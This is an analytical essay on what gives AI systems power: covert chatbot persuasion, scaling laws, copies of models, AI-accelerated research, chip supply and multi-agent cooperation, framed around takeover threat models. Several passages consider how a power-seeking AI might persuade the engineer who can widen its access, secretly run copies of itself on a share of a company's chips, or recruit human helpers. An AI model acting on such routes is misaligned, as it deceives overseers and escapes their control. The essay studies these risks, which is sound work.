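### Persuasion in disguise

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. To see what happens when people haven't, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After a month, the researchers assigned some of the voters to a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

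Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance.

The main difficulty was finding an opening to discuss universal basic income. It came up in only about 3.4% of the conversations, even after Velez's team added economic news and suggested topics, and 40% of the users never encountered it. Rarity explains only part of the result, because even the people who did hear the arguments moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one.

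These users were also slightly more likely than others to think the chatbot was biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company's chatbot would have to argue more often or more forcefully to have much effect, which would make it easier to catch. But they had told their chatbot to be restrained and had not trained it to persuade. A system that learned by trial and error which remarks changed people's minds without arousing suspicion might do better.

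### From skill to power

A good forecast is useful only to someone who can act on it, and it gives an advantage only if rivals don't have one just as good. An investor whose forecasts are no better than the market price can't reliably make money by betting against it. Bots that match professional forecasters are therefore a cheap substitute for a service that governments and banks can already buy. They could still help an AI system that needed thousands of forecasts an hour, or forecasts on matters it was keeping secret.

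Persuasion is closer to power because it changes what other people do. But the persuader must reach them and hold their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that whoever runs a platform can keep a persuader off it. They also think the companies that build persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions it argues for.

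An AI system seeking power for itself might need to persuade only the engineer who can widen its access, rather than the public. An engineer who works with it all day gives it far more time to do so than a stranger in an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but their results don't measure it, because their participants stood to lose at most a pound, while an engineer who breaks her employer's rules could lose her job.

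A takeover may also not require the kind of persuasion that Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is about. An AI system that recruited helpers the way Cortés and the East India Company did would only have to offer people something they already wanted, which is usually easier than persuading them to act against their own interests.

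## What more computing power buys an AI system

How much ability an AI system gains from extra computing power depends on how its developers use that power. They can train a better model, run the model longer on each problem, or run more copies of it.

### Training a better model

A language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in its training text. *Loss* measures how poor its predictions are. If the model gave a probability of *q* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Developers average the loss over many tokens.

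In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that their loss followed a simple formula, or *scaling law*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody could predict every word of a text. The other two terms are avoidable loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, corrected the estimates of the constants to 1.817 for *E*, 482 for *A*, 2,085 for *B*, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β.

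A developer with ten times the training compute can make both *N* and *D* about 3.2 times as large. The table applies the formula to Hoffmann's best-known model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token.

| Training compute | Loss | Avoidable loss | Typical probability of the right token |
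|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.973 | 0.156 | 13.9% |
| 10 times as much | 1.920 | 0.103 | 14.7% |
| 100 times | 1.886 | 0.069 | 15.2% |
| 1,000 times | 1.863 | 0.046 | 15.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss. By this measure, even a thousandfold increase seems to bring very little improvement.

But small improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.5%, it does so 61% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The argument helps explain why Altman thinks the next tenfold increase in resources is worth paying for. Developers can't work out from the scaling law how much more reliable an agent becomes when its loss falls, so they have to find out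 by testing.

Developers no longer follow the formula. It minimizes the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, but a model with millions of users also has to be cheap to run, so companies train smaller models on far more text than Hoffmann's team recommended. They also spend a growing share of training compute on reinforcement learning, which follows a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured that curve in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. As compute increased, performance rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Some changes to the training method raised the maximum performance, while extra compute only brought the model closer to that maximum.

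Extra computing power evidently still helps. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and to investment in its organisation.

### Letting it think longer

A model with more time to think can try a problem repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. But a person or program still has to identify the successful attempt.

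*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model gains from using more computing power to attempt a problem repeatedly. One model fixed 16% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. A bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. On problems without an automatic check, methods for choosing among the answers, such as picking the most common one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

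More recent results for agents also show steady gains where success is easy to recognise. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Letting agents use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Better models made a much bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

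Thinking longer can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues gave models simple counting questions that included irrelevant details. The longer some models reasoned, the more the details distracted them. Agents that work through a screen may be unable to use extra time well. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) finds that agents stay on track through long programming tasks, but the tasks they can manage by looking at a screen are 10 to 100 times shorter than those they can manage with text.

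### Running more copies

Running a trained model takes so much less compute than training it that the computers used for training can run a very large number of copies. For each token a model produces, it does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per parameter for each token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters. The compute for a whole training run is therefore about 6 × *N* × *D*, and the number of tokens that the same compute could produce is

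(6 × *N* × *D*) / (2 × *N*) = 3 × *D*

Training a model takes about three times as much compute per token as generating text with it, whatever the model's size. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the same compute could generate about 45 trillion. If each running copy of the model is a worker that produces 10 tokens a second, that is 4.5 trillion seconds of work, or about 143,000 years. If the training run took 100 days, the same computers could run about 520,000 workers at once.

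These workers never sleep. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 625,000 years to put in the same hours, about twice the 300,000 person-years in Grace's Manhattan Project example. But the calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each copy is as good as a human worker, which is the hardest condition to meet.
- Ten tokens a second is enough. A worker that had to reason at 100 tokens a second would cut the total to 14,300 years.
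- The chips are as efficient at producing text as at training. They usually aren't, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.
- Rereading long documents takes no extra compute, although in practice it can take a lot.

In a 2022 Cold Takes essay on AI defeating "all of us combined", Karnofsky estimated that the computers used to create the first human-level AI system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He relied on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, in which the system takes roughly 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ a second to run. Those figures give about 317 million copies. This is about 2,200 times higher than 143,000 because he expected training to need far more compute, relative to running the system, than it does in the Llama example.

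A company can also use more compute than it used for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have as much computing power as about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and the chips run at a tenth of their maximum speed. Each chip could then run 50 workers at 10 tokens a second, and OpenAI could run 85 million. That is within a factor of four of Karnofsky's estimate, although OpenAI would have to stop serving its customers to run that many.

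On the same assumptions, an AI system that secretly controlled one in a thousand of those chips could run 85,000 copies of itself. It would have much more trouble training a better successor in secret, since that could occupy a whole data centre for months.

### Ideas and data

Better methods can also let developers reach the same loss with less compute. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for a factor of about 7,000 in this improvement, mostly from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

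The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that methods for small models had improved much more slowly than those for large models. An AI system with excellent ideas but few chips might therefore gain much less from its ideas than a large company would. It might also have trouble finding out which ideas work best at a large scale.

Growth in compute and better methods both affect how quickly the number of copies of an AI system could rise. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind imagined 1,000 copies of a human-level system multiplying tenfold each year, which would make 100 million after five years. They think this could produce superintelligence even if no copy ever became more capable than a person, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper.

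Compute alone is not growing that fast. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become about a million in five years. Reaching 100 million would also require methods that cut the compute each copy needs by a factor of 2.5 every year. That matches the estimated past rate of improvement, but the estimate is for training, and efficiency gains in training don't always carry over to running a model.

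Data could run short before compute does. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what Llama 3 used. If developers keep increasing data and model size in equal proportion, they will need the whole stock once training compute reaches 400 times Llama 3's, which takes a little over four years if compute grows fourfold each year.

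Reinforcement learning relaxes this limit for tasks whose results a computer can check. A model can attempt new programming problems indefinitely and learn from the attempts that pass the tests. Nobody can generate reliable data this way about how a real government would respond to a crisis.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems improve the methods used to build them, more compute could improve their abilities much faster than past trends suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Its research does not necessarily go eight times as fast, because someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. If writing code took half of the researchers' time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant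 coding would only double its speed.

METR estimated an acceleration of about this size by a different method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

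The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

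One of the two main challenges to METR's explanation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The likely cause then was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same change arriving later. If so, it is a single step up in speed rather than the start of a feedback loop.

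The other challenge is that Anthropic may simply have run more experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but researchers also need compute to test ideas before the main training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

pace of software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × experiment compute⁰·⁴⁵

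With the same compute, ten times as much labour (by people and AI combined) makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If compute also increases tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. If Anthropic increased compute in proportion to labour, AI's own share of the acceleration is less than half. He infers this purchase from the company's incentives rather than from its accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate compute, which would make the claim easier to check.

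In Tadepalli's model, a shortage of chips slows AI research but never stops it. The shortage would matter more if some ideas could be tested only in very large experiments, because extra researchers would then have to wait for chips. Discoveries may also become harder to make. If ten times the labour makes research 3.5 times as fast but the next discovery takes 3.5 times as much research, discoveries arrive no faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was studying a company whose compute spending was growing fourfold a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could be less than a year away if the trend continues.

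Google DeepMind's experience has apparently been different. According to Decrypt, the lab reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of model ability had kept rising steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

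Both of Google's statements could be true. If the remaining problems are getting harder, AI might contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace. The lab may also have sped up since October. The comparison with Anthropic is difficult because Google assessed itself with its own index, while outsiders assessed Anthropic. Still, if help from AI were enough to double the pace of research, a company whose AI writes most of its code would probably have noticed by October.

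### China's shortage of chips

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, which provides an imperfect natural experiment on how much compute matters. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the centre's electrical capacity from the cooling equipment, and infers which Huawei chips the centre probably contains from when its buildings opened. The centre's estimated computing power is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much.

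The record for a single site was about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese site is therefore about 27 months behind, but Chinese models are much closer to the leaders. Epoch AI has estimated that they trailed the best American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the best Chinese models are still only months behind.

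Diminishing returns to compute would produce this pattern, but so would imitation. Chinese developers can read American research and train their models on the output of American ones, which is cheaper than making the original discoveries. Leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap in ability is probably wider than it appears.

Comparing single sites is also a crude way to compare countries. Chinese companies can combine several data centres, and some use American chips. Much of the computing power in the United States is used for things other than building the best models. The projected gap in future supply is even larger than the gap between sites. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. This implies that Nvidia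 will produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

If models remain similar, the main benefit of a large lead in compute may be being able to run more copies. A country with 14 times the compute could run 14 times as many AI workers of the same quality, or let each one think much longer.

### Problems without clear answers

Heylighen accepts that computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as theorem proving, coding and chess. He thinks it helps much less with societies, markets and ecosystems, because reliable information about them is limited and unforeseen events keep changing them. For example, police may learn from crime statistics where burglaries are common, but no amount of computing power would let them predict who will commit one on a particular evening, because the necessary facts about people's feelings and circumstances are not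 in any data set.

He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Rewriting its own software may make a system faster, but it doesn't teach the system anything new about the outside world. For that, the system has to observe and experiment, and he thinks people using AI and scientific instruments together will do that best.

As evidence, Heylighen cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI and asked each paper's authors to review the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. In the main experiments, each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing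 for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing machines that crashed. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when these failed, concluded that the model's internal workings contained no useful signal.

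More money would not have helped, because the agents left about 60% or more of their model budgets unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

The study supports Heylighen's view that plentiful compute can achieve little, but the reason differs from his. The agents lacked the judgement to see which ideas deserved more work. They did not lack information about an unpredictable world, since the experiments ran on computers and human researchers had made progress on the same questions. Better training might supply the missing judgement, and extra compute could then be useful. The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument about irreducible uncertainty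 Heylighen relies on, co-wrote the study.

Mathematical results from the following months show how much more agents can achieve when a computer can check their answers. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The model had no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In November, a research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), in half the time Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents.

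These proofs are consistent with Heylighen's view of well-structured problems. But finding a proof also takes judgement about which approaches are promising, so AI systems evidently have some of that judgement, at least in mathematics.

A long task can still be hard when its rules are clear. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested 14 configurations of leading models for seven hours in a survival computer game. Most could stay alive, make basic objects and recover from errors. They did worse at turning plans into long sequences of actions and at keeping track of small details over several hours.

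AI systems have improved rapidly at forecasting, which is also open-ended, and this counts against the strongest version of Heylighen's claim. But none of these studies isolates the effect of compute on open-ended work. A more direct test would be to give the same agent compute budgets of $300, $3,000 and $30,000 for the same research question and see whether the reviewers' scores rose with the budget.

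## Whether AI systems build up knowledge and cooperate in groups

Most AI tests measure one system at a time. Testing Stone Age hunters individually would have revealed little about what people would eventually do together. If the cultural account of human power is right, we should also ask whether many AI systems achieve more together than one does, and whether they keep what they learn.

*Machine Culture* (2023), by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, describes culture as evolving through variation (people try new things), transmission (others learn them) and selection (some spread and others disappear). Machines already take part in all three. Go players have learned unfamiliar moves from the program AlphaGo, language models pass on human knowledge, and recommendation algorithms influence which posts spread. In these cases machines contribute to human culture. AI systems would have their own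 culture if all three processes operated among them.

### What copies of a model share

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that no single human was ever intelligent enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, and that millions of humans did it by accumulating culture. He expected developers to make many copies of any generally intelligent system, because more copies do more work, and to let the copies share what they discover.

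The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). In his imaginary Google, an AI chief executive called "mega-Sundar" oversees every product through copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. The company can also copy whole teams that have worked well together. Patel says he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

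A developer can already make an exact copy of a model, along with the record of what it has done so far on a task, whereas a company cannot copy its best engineer. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list this among the advantages digital minds have that grow with computing power.

Copies are much worse at sharing what they learn while working. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever an agent works out is lost at the end of the job unless someone saves it. Other copies can read its notes, as human colleagues can, but only further training adds the knowledge to the model's parameters. Copies do pool their learning during training, by averaging the adjustments each one calculates from its share of the data. Mega-Sundar would have to do something similar continuously while it worked. Genewein and colleagues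 list this kind of continual learning among the abilities researchers are still trying to add.

AI models can communicate quickly, but doing so takes a lot of compute. A model can read several books in seconds. However, it usually has to put its reasoning into words before another copy can use it, and every copy that reads the message uses compute to process it. Patel expects models to exchange their internal representations directly, which he thinks would almost eliminate misunderstandings. Researchers are experimenting with this, but most teams of agents still use text.

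Copies also start with the same training, so their goals may be more alike than those of any human workforce. But Ngo thinks the members of a collective may still have different goals, which would make the collective less single-minded than one equally capable system. He adds that competition between members could lead the whole group to behave dangerously, just as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

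### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Each team had the same total compute as the single agent. In one design, the members worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the others, a manager divided and checked the work, the members debated, or the team did some of both. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

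| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Working from a command line | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

The financial tasks divide easily because one agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third studies its operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps, each of which depends on the last. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object. Only the third agent was necessary, since looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

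Across the six kinds of task, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Teams whose members worked separately came last on five of the six. That design is rather weak, because it had no step for comparing the members' answers or voting on them.

Teams also use much of their token budget to communicate. A single agent took about seven turns to finish a task, and the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. With a typical budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn, but a member of the ten-agent team would have only about 31, barely enough for a sentence or two.

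Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will lose their advantage on each task as models improve, and will be most useful on tasks that a single agent still often fails. The threshold is a rough guide because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results. The experiments also used models from 2025 and much smaller budgets than an agent working for days would have.

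*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise finds that performance rises with the number of agents and then falls. On logic and abstract algebra, one model's accuracy fell by 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight. Token use rose with the square of the number of agents, as we would expect if each agent reads every other agent's messages. Eight agents would then read 56 messages in total each round, and 80 agents would read 6,320.

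Human organisations avoid this problem by limiting who has to talk to whom. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies the same remedy to AI agents and finds that structured communication lets teams grow with less overhead. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he observed that adding people to a late project makes it later.

### One agent with the same compute

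Many impressive results for teams of AI agents come from comparisons in which the team used more compute. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a team of its agents did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal research tests. But on a public test of web research, the number of tokens an agent used alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required linking several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person's mother was born. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38% for teams that debated and 34% for teams that divided the question into parts. Teams did better only with the smallest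 budget, 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that team members write on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a witness statement can't reveal more about the crime than the full statement does. An agent that made perfect use of *C* would therefore do at least as well as a team relying on *M*.

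Real models don't use *C* perfectly. They miss facts in long or cluttered documents, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team that filters and checks the material may then do better. The theorem also assumes the single agent already has all the information. If the information is spread across ten archives, ten agents can search them in about a tenth of the time one agent would need, which might be decisive in a contest where speed matters.

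### Passing on skills

AI systems can accumulate culture only if later ones benefit from what earlier ones learned. Jonathan Cook and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with small agents that learned simple memory and navigation tasks by trial and error. Each new generation could watch the previous one and explore for itself. These agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime, provided the training balanced copying with exploration.

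Language-model agents can pass on experience by keeping a written memory. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), teams with such a memory improved from one task to the next. Larger teams usually did better, but with one model, teams of three overtook teams of five, and with another, teams of five overtook teams of seven after about the fifth task.

In Henrich's model, a craft needs many learners because most fall short of the expert. Developers can copy an AI system exactly and keep a backup, so a population of AI systems would not lose techniques the way people on an isolated island might. But exact copies don't surpass the original. Improvement requires some copies to try something different and a way to recognise which attempts worked. With both, even one system could keep improving, because it could discard every failed experiment and return to its best version.

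Each version of AlphaZero learned from games that earlier versions had played against themselves, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a form of cultural evolution. They also cite evidence that models get worse, or at least stop improving, when developers repeatedly train them on unfiltered output from earlier models, which passes on mistakes as well as knowledge.

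Selection is easy in board games and feasible in programming, but much harder in politics or business, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. Accumulating knowledge therefore faces the same difficulty as reinforcement learning.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the largest experiment so far, but it had almost no controls. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) analysed posts from 27,269 agents and found about 100,000 mentions of governance and 81,000 of cooperation. It concludes that the agents developed in three to five days the institutions that human societies took millennia to develop.

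That conclusion goes too far. A model trained on thousands of constitutions can write about government on its first day, and the paper leaves open whether the agents were really coordinating or just repeating patterns from their training. *Autoreflection* (2026) adds that some accounts may have belonged to people pretending to be agents. Better evidence of an accumulating culture would be agents that could do something in their fifth week that they could not have done in their first.

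### Cooperation in repeated games

Knowledge spreads more easily in groups whose members help one another. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) tests whether models learn to do this in the donor game. One agent decides how much of its money to give to another, which receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its money. Donors learn how the recipient has treated others, so generosity can bring an agent more money later. After each generation, the richest half of the agents survive, and new agents see their strategies.

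Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became the most cooperative, followed by those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents did even better when they could give up some of their own resources to punish others, but the other two models did not benefit from this option. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

In 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues reported mixed results for GPT-4 in two-player games. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once. In another game, where the players preferred different options but both gained by choosing the same one, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite instead of taking turns. It did better when the researchers first asked it to predict the other player's move.

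Agents may agree more easily when their interests don't conflict. Also in 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same name for something. Groups of up to 200 settled on a shared name, although no agent could see the whole group.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. But the donor game shows that identical copies of a model don't automatically cooperate, since every member of the least cooperative society was a copy of GPT-4o. Agents that exploit one another make a poor research team, and would also have trouble conspiring to take over from people.

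### Levy's reason for AI systems to keep humans

Levy argues that AI systems with a culture of their own would have a selfish reason to let humans flourish. He thinks rivals with different views examine each other's theories thoroughly, while like-minded groups tend to become more extreme in their beliefs. AI systems would therefore benefit from having billions of humans around whose assumptions differ from theirs. Levy also expects people to adopt the systems' inventions, as rival human groups have often adopted each other's, which would help people keep up and remain useful.

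Current language models seem to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim, Kenny Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025. In one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

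Shared mistakes limit how much a crowd can add. Suppose a group averages its members' estimates, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. Then *N* members are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten members are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are worth only two. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team of agents faces a ceiling of this kind or would keep gaining independent evidence as it grew. Its title refers to a finding that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull in a group.

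These results support Levy's claim that AI systems would benefit from diversity, but humans may not be the best source of it. Kim and colleagues gave a web-research test to 13 teams that mixed different models. Mixed teams with a manager scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. Weaker members can therefore hurt a team's performance more than their different views help it. Humans would be the weaker members if AI systems became much more capable, which is why Levy hopes humans won't fall too far behind.

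Levy admits that AI systems could also create diversity among themselves, but suggests that using the variety that already exists may be more efficient than simulating it. He may be right for now. Developers can easily tell one copy to be a sceptic and another an optimist, but Genewein and colleagues describe the specialisation in today's teams as often superficial. They could probably get deeper differences by training separate models on different data and tasks, though this would take more compute. Humans would then be valuable only while their ideas cost less than equally original ones from machines.

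Even if Levy is right, an AI system could value people's ideas without giving people power. Conservationists value the genetic diversity of gorillas, but humans still decide what happens to the forest. An AI system might get the human opinions it needed from only a few thousand people, or from their books.

### An intelligence explosion among societies

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect any rapid growth in machine intelligence to come from societies of humans and AI agents, in which agents copy themselves, divide up problems and recombine the results. They reject the idea that one enormous mind will improve itself until it surpasses everyone.

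Their experimental evidence comes from inside individual models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their thoughts before answering, and these often read like a conversation in which different voices question and correct one another. This conversational style became more common in similar models even though developers rewarded them only for correct answers. When researchers encouraged it, accuracy improved on hard problems.

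This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning. But one model produced all the voices, so the experiments are at least as consistent with a single mind arguing with itself as with a society of separate minds. Tran and Kiela's results support the same conclusion, because their single agents did about as well as teams when both had the same amount of reasoning.

Evans and colleagues also appeal to history. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let people accumulate knowledge, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing how they affected the economy.

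These examples fit the cultural account of human power, but humans had no alternative to becoming more social because they couldn't enlarge their brains, whereas AI developers can train bigger models. Ngo thinks doubling the size of one person's brain would add much more intelligence than bringing in a second person, because the parts of one brain develop to fit each other. He also says a group can reorganise itself much more easily than a brain can.

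The two routes could also merge. Genewein and colleagues count groups of agents as one of four possible paths to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new kinds of AI and self-improvement. They expect progress on one path to help the others.

### How far compute can buy group ability

Belonging to a large society let humans get around the limits of one brain. An AI developer can divide the same chips between a larger model, longer thinking and more copies. Messages, written memories and experiments with new methods also use compute. Group ability in AI systems therefore depends mostly on compute, so it is only partly an alternative to compute as an explanation of power.

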